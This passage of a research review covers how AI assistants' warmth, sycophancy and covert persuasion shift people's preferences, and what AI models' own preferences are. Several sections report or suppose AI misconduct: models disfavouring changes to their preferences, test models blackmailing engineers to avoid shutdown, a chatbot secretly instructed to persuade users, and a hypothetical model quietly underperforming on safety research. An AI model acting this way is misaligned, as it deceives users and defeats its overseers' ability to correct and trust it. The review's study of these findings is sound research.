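The warm versions' lead in the first row shrank by about 0.36 points per session, as their ratings fell by 0.17 points and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People tired of the warmth, but slightly more of the change came from people coming to like the cold versions more.

Developers usually collect ratings from single conversations. Here, a developer who looked only at first sessions would have seen the warm versions lead by nearly three times as much as they did after twenty sessions. The developer would still have picked the more engaging version, since the warm ones were ahead throughout. If both trends continued in a straight line, the lead would disappear after about eleven more sessions, but nobody tested that.

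The evidence that wanting grew is weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the rise may partly be a reaction to the trial ending. The wish for companionship is better evidence, because the researchers adjusted for participants' answers before the trial. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation, and its warmth made no detectable difference to this wish a month later. Repeated contact therefore seems to matter, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

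Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. But 68% of participants wanted it more by the end and 41% liked it less, so 28% would fit both descriptions if the two trends were unrelated. The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. The comparison between versions is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

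The effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models for warmth, and the typical 2025 release fell between unmodified Llama and this peak. People felt only slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, and a month of these conversations had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health, so the benefit to them does not seem to justify their growing wish for AI company.

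### Choosing between AI and a person

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied a choice that is closer to a preference in the strict sense. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random for a five-minute text conversation, whatever they had chosen. Afterwards, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. These are the results for the 944 people in the final analysis, with the first column calculated from the published group sizes:

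| Conversation partner | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Another participant | 62% | 46% |

People who had talked to the AI were 25 percentage points more likely to choose AI next time. The difference appeared whether they had first wanted an AI or a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that people tend to stick with whichever partner they have experienced, and worry that easy access to AI will draw people away from each other.

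Compared with people's first choices, however, the total barely changed after the conversation with the AI, while many people switched to choosing a person after the conversation with a stranger. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because the two questions differed slightly and no group answered both without a conversation in between. But it suggests that contact with people can shift the preference at least as much as contact with AI.

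Much of this shift may come from learning what each kind of listener is like. After talking to the AI, participants rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Those who talked to a stranger found people much less judgmental than they had expected. Participants may have wanted a kind listener all along and changed only their beliefs about who could be one.

Shi and colleagues also analysed a trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants said before and after the trial whether they would choose AI to talk about personal issues with, and separately whether they would choose a person.

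| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted only when conversations became personal. The group in the middle row doesn't clearly fit this pattern. Fewer than a tenth of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet its interest in AI rose almost as much. Perhaps a few personal conversations are enough to shift preferences, or perhaps people become more willing to confide in an assistant they have found useful for other things.

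Drop-out is a problem in this trial, as only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled met the requirements for the analysis. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group would choose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap if the groups were about equal in size. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have left the personal group, and they might also have been the hardest to win over. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial answers, but this only partly solves the problem.

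Two studies found little evidence that memory of a user strengthens an assistant's effect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice every day for five days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had their answers to a long questionnaire. People felt closer to the model each day, at about the same rate with all three versions. Kirk and colleagues also found that access to past conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. A model accumulates little information about a user in five days, so years of shared history could still matter.

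Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the questionnaire group. Everyone in the trial used AI, so the trial can't show whether AI caused this change. It might instead have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

### Assistants that agree

Warmth differs from sycophancy because a friendly assistant can still disagree. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of agreement in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral. The conversations were about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

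Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the assistant and from close friends and family. They preferred people overall, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although it spent about as much time with other people.

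The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing other people with the AI. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13. On this account, Hanna's sister listens as well as she always did, but Hanna now judges her by a higher standard because of the assistant.

This is good evidence that an agreeable assistant is more attractive as an adviser than a neutral one, but weaker evidence that people's preferences kept moving, because the difference appeared early and then persisted. The survey before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the assigned chatbot, so the researchers couldn't measure how far each person's preferences had moved. The group without AI didn't fill in the weekly surveys.

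In another of the team's experiments, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

People can rate an assistant lower when it puts accuracy first. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions that made it more or less sycophantic. On a test in which a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. In conversations about policy and writing, people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the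 sycophantic versions about the same as the one without special instructions, which already often agreed with users.

The evidence on whether sycophancy also changes people's opinions is mixed. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions with different versions of an assistant, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. How often people changed their opinion did not differ significantly between versions, though those who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion. Naveed and Fain cite an earlier experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. With only about 50 people per version, the newer study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Counting changes of opinion also doesn't distinguish moves towards an extreme from moves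 towards the middle.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how an assistant that agrees with someone could make them more certain without telling them anything false. In its mathematical model, the assistant picks examples that fit the user's guess, and the user treats them as a fair sample. Suppose someone is trying to work out a rule for choosing numbers from 1 to 100. They think "multiples of ten" and "even numbers" are equally likely, and the rule is actually "even numbers". They mention "multiples of ten", and the assistant offers 40 as an example.

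There are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers, so a fair draw is five times as likely to produce 40 if the rule is "multiples of ten" than if it is "even numbers". Seeing 40 therefore raises the user's confidence in the wrong rule, "multiples of ten", from 50% to 83%, and a second example, 70, raises it to 96%. Both examples are correct, since both numbers are even, but a fair draw from the even numbers would have ruled out the wrong rule 80% of the time.

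If Hanna hints that she would like the new job and hears only about people who were happy they moved, her preference for taking it will strengthen in the same way, though her values may not have changed. Hearing about the people who regretted moving could bring back her old preference, but not if she had come to care more about her career.

### Covert and open persuasion

A company might also use an assistant to argue against what its users think. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, a randomly chosen group got a version that followed secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation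 offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
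| Typical length of the argument | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert version rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Adjusting for this doubles the estimated effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most opportunities received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument, even when they are frequent.

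The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. In an experiment during the ordinary-use period, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media more favourably to some of them than to others. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations at first to 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% remained. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would be 0.22 standard deviations after three weeks, still more than six times the covert effect.

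Support for a policy is a preference, but the survey can't show why it changed. People may have learned something about the policy's effects or come to care more about poverty. People in the covert group also noticed more bias and were slightly less willing to continue using the chatbot or recommend it. A company that tried this would therefore risk losing users to achieve only a small change in opinion.

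### Values and moral judgments

Psychologists use "values" to mean broad goals such as achievement, security or care for others. Values usually change slowly over years, and two studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether a short conversation can change them.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After writing advice on each one, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma only, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

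The conversations shifted people towards personal goals, mainly achievement and power, and away from social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the reading group on a six-point scale, and was similar for all three models. It had disappeared by the third dilemma, which people faced minutes later without AI. This looks more like a constructed preference than a changed value. The conversation brought certain considerations to mind, and people answered the questionnaire while these were still on their minds. The effect could still matter, because people often ask for advice just before they decide.

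The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so most of the reading group spent less time on the dilemma before answering. The extra time could account for some of the shift. Both groups also saw AI-written text, so the study can't show how either would have compared with people who thought about the dilemma alone.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reach a more alarming conclusion in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. In Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with another that kept to non-moral subjects. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the cases again.

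| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral subjects (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint of 5 and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed people towards the middle. Random error in the first ratings would also make later ratings move towards the middle. Someone who usually gives a case 4 but happened to give it 3 will probably rate it higher next time, even without a conversation. The average change in the control cases doesn't show this effect, because it combines high ratings that tend to fall with low ones that tend to rise. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Choosing the direction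 of the argument at random would be a cleaner design.

Although the paper's title refers to moral values, the participants rated the same few cases each time. They might have remembered an argument about the manager's relative without judging any other case differently. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma, so the two results are compatible. A deliberate argument may change a person's verdict on a particular case for weeks, while an open-ended conversation changes which values are on their mind for a few minutes. Neither study shows that a conversation with AI has lastingly changed what someone cares about in general.

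### Comparison groups and follow-up

The trials differ in what they compared and in how long researchers waited before questioning participants again. The participant counts are for the main analysis.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated conversations | 2,028 | Colder versions of the AI | End of four weeks of use |
| Shi and colleagues, short conversation | 944 | Talking to a stranger | Straight after |
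| Shi and colleagues, daily use | 981 | Other topics | End of 28 days of use |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Neutral or challenging AI, or none | End of three weeks of use |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | AI without personal information | End of five days of use |
| Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion | 2,566 | Ordinary AI | End of eight weeks of use |
| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | Reading AI-written text | Next task |
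| Teng and colleagues | 47 | Talking about non-moral subjects | Two weeks after |

The smallest study is one of the few that followed up with people after a break. None of the trials of repeated use in the table measured people again after they stopped, so their results could reflect either a lasting change in preference or a habit that would fade, like the phone use in the earlier experiment.

Most of the comparisons are between kinds of AI, so they can show that warmth or agreement has an effect, but not how people would have changed without any AI (the inaction baseline). This limit helps explain why two trials seem to conflict. Feeling understood by the AI declined over the weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial and increased in Ibrahim and colleagues'. Both trials are large, so sample size is little reason to prefer one result. But random assignment supports only the comparison between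 versions of the AI, and in both trials people felt better understood by the warmer or more agreeable version. The trends over time could differ because half of Kirk's participants were discussing government policy, or because the models and questions were different.

Scheduled conversations also differ from ordinary use. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them, and that those willing to take part may not be typical. Velez and colleagues came closest to everyday use by letting people choose what to talk about, but paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. Few of their participants heard much of the argument, mainly because they could choose their own topics. Trials that assign personal topics can't show how often people would choose to confide in an assistant.

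A trial could address several of these problems by adding a group that answers the same questions without using AI, then stopping the conversations for everyone and repeating the questions a month later. If Hanna still preferred the assistant to her sister then, habit would be a less likely explanation. She might still have learned that the assistant was a better listener than she had thought, so the researchers would also need to ask what she believed about both.

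## How training changes an AI system's own preferences

The assistants in these trials also have preferences, if the word means only that their choices follow regular patterns. In this sense, a model prefers one outcome to another if it picks the first in most conversations, even when the wording changes. Such a pattern does not show whether the model experiences anything.

A model's parameters stay fixed between rounds of training, and without a memory feature it starts every conversation from scratch. Asking the same version the same question next month therefore reveals little more than asking it twice today. Its answers change when the prompt changes or when developers train it further.

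### Coherent rankings, inconsistent answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Then they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the model's choices as well as possible:

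P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a value of 0 into a probability of 50% and a value of 1 into 84%. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but it allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more definite preferences, and that utilities fitted to those preferences predicted the models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular (x preferred to y, y to z and z to x), compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

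If a model always picks whichever option comes first, combining the two orders records it as choosing each outcome half the time, so a response to the layout looks like indifference. Combining the orders is a reasonable way to cancel this bias, much like shuffling the positions of responses for human annotators. But it means a model can have coherent preferences on average while any single answer depends on the order.

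In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found that the principles models say they favour can differ from those they follow in specific situations. They first asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, to establish each model's stated principles. They then gave the models specific scenarios that varied one detail at a time, such as the gender of a name or the size of the stakes. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

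The averages are similar, but the results vary by topic. On questions about reciprocity, the difference was 62 points for GPT-4.1 and 29 for Gemini. On moral questions, it was 24 for GPT-4.1 and 42 for Gemini. A developer who tested one model on one topic could therefore reach very different conclusions about the consistency of language models, depending on which model and topic they chose.

Some of these differences are also not contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays a man called Peter and has to say which of two women he likes. The model answers the general question with a belief about people and the scenario with a guess about a character. In another item, the model agrees or disagrees that language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then has to complete a sentence about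 a nurse with "she" or "he", so no single answer can be neutral.

Gu and colleagues call the choices in their scenarios revealed preferences, while Mazeika and colleagues call very similar A-or-B answers stated preferences. In both cases the model is answering a hypothetical question with no consequences. Both groups agree that a model's general statements are a poor guide to its choices. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny valuing people differently by country, yet its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

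Assistants that shop or book travel need to estimate how much a user values each option, as well as which one the user prefers. Suppose Hanna describes what she wants from a flight, and a model estimates that she would pay up to $400 for flight A and $340 for flight B. A costs $360 and B costs $320, so A leaves her $40 better off and B only $20. If someone asks the same model how much B's price would have to change to make her indifferent between the two flights, the answer should be that B must become $20 cheaper. If the answer is instead that B could cost $10 more, the assistant would book A based on the first estimates and B based on the second.

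Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models in this way. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The researchers then chose one dollar value for each item so that the values together matched all of a model's answers as closely as possible. The error columns in the table show the remaining gap between the answers and those values, as a percentage of listed prices. The last two columns compare the two methods of asking on 48 pairs of offers.

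| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Methods gave different amounts | Methods favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
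| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The last two columns count only differences too large to be random variation between answers. Qwen had the fewest disagreements even though its error for hotels was the largest. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which would make real inconsistencies harder to detect. For apartments and hotels, the three commercial models at the top had smaller errors than the three open-weight ones, which matches the trend Mazeika and colleagues found. For flights, GPT-OSS did better than two of the commercial models.

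The findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because Mazeika and colleagues mostly used one format, a choice between A and B, while the largest disagreements in Ford and colleagues' experiment were between formats. People's preferences can also vary with the format. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose one bet but put the higher price on the other. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

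Ford and colleagues asked models to estimate what a described person would pay, which is slightly different from testing the models' own preferences. A model could have stable preferences and still be bad at estimating what someone else would pay for a hotel room. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, and people might have been just as inconsistent.

### Why an agent might protect its preferences

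If a model has coherent preferences, it may also have preferences about whether developers change them. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Such an agent predicts the results of each available action, including replacing its utility function, and scores them with the function it has now.

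Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk about the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. An arsonist offers it a new goal, burning them. The agent can foresee that if it accepts, it will happily spend its future burning books. It refuses because it still loves books when it makes the decision. Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even though taking revenge would use up resources, and let others know about it to deter them from attacking.

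In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that whether a rational agent would change its own utility function depends on which utility function it uses to score future outcomes. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score.

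Suppose the program currently gets 1 point for each win and expects to win 60 of its next 100 games. If it rewrites its utility function to give 1 point for every game, win or lose, it will have no reason to play well and will win perhaps 5 of the 100.

| How the program scores the future | Keep the function | Rewrite it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present function, foreseeing how it will play | 60 | 5 | Keep |
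| By the function it will have at the time | 60 | 100 | Rewrite |
| By its present function, assuming it will play as before | 60 | 60 | Either |

The first row is Omohundro's argument. In the second row, the program ranks the same two options in the opposite order because it counts the satisfaction of a future self that anything would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues' real-time reward has the same structure, since the later Bob scores the conspiracy theories. People face a similar choice when they judge a life that would change their values. The program in the third row may damage itself by accident because it ranks the options equally.

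Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. For the first kind of agent, they show that every best policy makes only harmless changes to itself. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent would modify itself only when it strictly gained. The newer proof applies only if the agent knows what its modifications will do, and it doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board software to make it report wins that never happened.

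An agent that protects its preferences is useful only if those preferences are right. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers made a mistake in the original function, the agent will resist its correction. If the designers intended the function to improve as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to stop learning.

Language models don't contain an explicit utility function that they consult before acting, so neither the argument nor its reversal applies to them automatically. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models prefer to keep their preferences. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which it ranked them the opposite way, and measured how much it valued that future. The larger the model, the more it disfavoured reversals of its strongest preferences. The researchers stress that this doesn't show that models actively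 resist changes. In fictional test scenarios, however, models from several developers have sometimes acted to protect themselves and their goals, even by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown.

### Training that carries over to new situations

Developers can measure an induced shift in preferences much more directly in a model than in a person, because they can copy the model, train the copies differently and compare them. Nobody can observe how Hanna would have developed without her feed.

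In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to find out which kinds of training change a model's behaviour outside the situations it was trained on. In their tests, a model working towards a goal gets an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

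| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an AI declining the kind of opportunity presented in the tests, but the effect was still small. The researchers also tried selecting examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training, which depends on people's sometimes unreliable ratings. This worked even less well.

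In the training examples in the last row, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. Even so, this training matched the result of the larger set of practice dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and it produced the best overall behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores without reducing misconduct in the audits, so it mostly made the problem harder to detect.

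Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. The quality of the writing also mattered. When making the training data, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, a model trained on advice about dilemmas still had a misconduct rate of 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

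The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers suspect that in unfamiliar situations, models fall back on what they learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

Some of the training seems to have shaped the preferences of Claude, a character the model plays, without affecting everything else the model might do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models also answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

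The improvements survived a later round of reinforcement learning, and the models that started out better stayed ahead. But the researchers chose training tasks that rewarded harmlessness, so this was an easy test of persistence. The new behaviour would be less likely to survive long training on coding or other tasks that reward only success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But as Anthropic acknowledges, nobody tested whether these gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks either.

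### Training that doesn't carry over, or changes something else

Lindsey (2026), writing from inside the same company, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments above, in which the most obvious method also failed to generalise. Kutasov and colleagues set out to describe techniques that had worked surprisingly well, so their successes are not a fair sample of alignment training. Lindsey's remark is a better guide to what usually happens, though Lindsey gives no failure rate.

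Training could also shift a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Suppose that after a round of reinforcement learning, a model puts less effort into coding tasks when they are presented as safety research, and doesn't mention it. Its choices would reveal an unstated preference. A developer could detect this by giving the model pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful for detecting such preferences, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down.

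A regular pattern of this kind counts as a preference here, even if it does not come from a coherent goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to a collection of drives and heuristics that earned high scores in training, mainly on tasks that are hard to grade. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail by Claude 4 models to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The two explanations call for different remedies, because better grading would remove a reward for bad behaviour but would not teach a model how to act in a situation that its training never covered.

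## Which of a person's changing preferences to serve

The chess program kept or rewrote its utility function depending on whether it evaluated the future using its present function or its later one. An assistant that serves someone for years also has to choose between that person's present and later preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Both requests are hers, so an instruction to follow Alice's preferences doesn't tell the assistant which one to follow.

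Economists and philosophers worked on this problem long before there were AI assistants, mostly for people making decisions about their own lives.

### Binding a later self or planning around it

Economists usually study a mild form of the problem. According to Shefrin (2025), when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for instance by putting a task off until tomorrow and then putting it off again. The classic analysis is Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955).

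Suppose Hanna is deciding on Sunday whether to watch an hour of clips at bedtime on Monday. The clips are worth 6 to her, and being tired on Tuesday is worth −8. She gives half weight to anything in the future. On Sunday both the clips and the tiredness are in the future, so the hour is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and she plans to go to sleep. On Monday night the clips are immediate, so the hour is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and she watches them.

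If she instead halved the value of everything for each day of delay, the hour would be worth 6/2 − 8/4 = 1 on Sunday and 6 − 8/2 = 2 on Monday, so she would plan to watch and then do so. Monday's figure is always twice Sunday's under this rule, so the two never have opposite signs. Strotz showed that only discounting at a constant rate, as in this example, generally avoids such reversals.

A person who discounts in some other way, and knows it, can restrict her later choices in advance. Hanna could set a time limit on the app, as most of the phone users in the earlier experiment did when researchers gave them the tool. If a person can't restrict her later choices, she can anticipate them and pick the best plan she will actually carry out. For example, Hanna expects to watch the clips, so she moves Tuesday's early meeting to the afternoon.

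Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, objected that Strotz and other economists had discussed inconsistency and binding oneself but had missed the essence of the problem, which is self-control. People sometimes put the phone down without having set a time limit. A defender of Strotz could reply that willpower is another way to bind oneself, that it takes effort, and that a time limit is useful because it saves that effort.

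It is harder to say why Hanna's preference on Sunday should override her preference on Monday. With bedtime clips the question hardly matters, because on Tuesday she will probably be glad of the limit. Carroll and colleagues point out that work on self-control mostly deals with cases like this, where the right choice is clear. Alice's case is less clear, because she may be giving in to temptation or may have decided that a few pleasures are worth the risk. Her assistant could also hold her to a plan far more firmly than she could hold herself, at least if she can't switch it off, because it wouldn't be tempted.

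### Desires a person no longer has

*Later selves and moral principles* (1973), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes a more serious change of heart. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. His wife will be in the same position as Alice's assistant.

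Parfit thought that the links between a person's younger and older selves could weaken until it made sense to treat them rather like different people. On that view, the middle-aged man can't release his wife from a promise she made to someone else. But the view also weakens the young man's claim, because he is giving away what will be another man's land.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked whether desires that people have lost still give them reasons to act. If a person's interests consist in getting what they want, and they should care equally about every part of their life, then past desires should count as much as future ones, which few people believe. An obvious reply is that people want most things only on condition that they go on wanting them. Someone who wants ice cream tomorrow, for example, wants it only if they will still feel like it then. Parfit answered that some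 desires have no such condition, and gave the example of a person who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not they would still want it later.

Counting past desires could commit people to ambitions they have abandoned for good reasons, such as finding out that their poems are bad. This is a reason to discount desires that people have reconsidered and rejected, but it doesn't show that a desire stops counting just because it is in the past. People generally think they should respect the wishes of the dead, who no longer want anything. And if the theory excludes past desires because of when the person had them, it is no longer neutral about time, and someone could ask why desires that people don't yet have should count today.

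Recommender systems give weight to a person's past preferences, though no one has argued that they should. A platform builds its profile of a user from her past behaviour, and how quickly it discounts old clicks determines how long an abandoned interest keeps shaping her feed.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

A different difficulty is that people may not be able to find out what their future preferences will be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child. People without children can't know what being a parent would be like for them, so they can't assign a utility to it, and therefore can't use the usual method of comparing expected utilities.

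One response is to treat the unknown utility like any other uncertainty. Suppose Hanna values her life without children at 50. She thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 80 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth 20. Its expected value is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, which is more than 50, so she should have a child. She can make this calculation without knowing what parenthood feels like, because she can estimate the probabilities from the experience of people like her.

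Paul replies that someone who decides this way hands over one of the most personal choices in their life to statistics about other people. She suggests that people should instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. Her objection is about what makes a choice one's own, and it doesn't refute the calculation. The calculation may still be the best method available to an assistant or a recommender, which never had first-hand knowledge of its user's experiences. But better forecasts would not end the problem. Even if Hanna knew for certain that parenthood would be worth 80 to her as a parent, it might be worth only 30 by her present values, and she would still have to decide which number to use.

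### Averaging over selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes using both. He worked on the question while deciding whether to adopt a child. A blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes treating himself as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves". Each self has a utility function, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average:

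value of an option = Σ (weight of self i) × (utility of the option to self i)

Suppose Hanna is deciding whether to move to another city, and her selves value the options as follows. The future Hanna in each row is the person she would become if she made that choice.

| Option | Past Hanna | Present Hanna | Future Hanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 20 | 40 | 80 |
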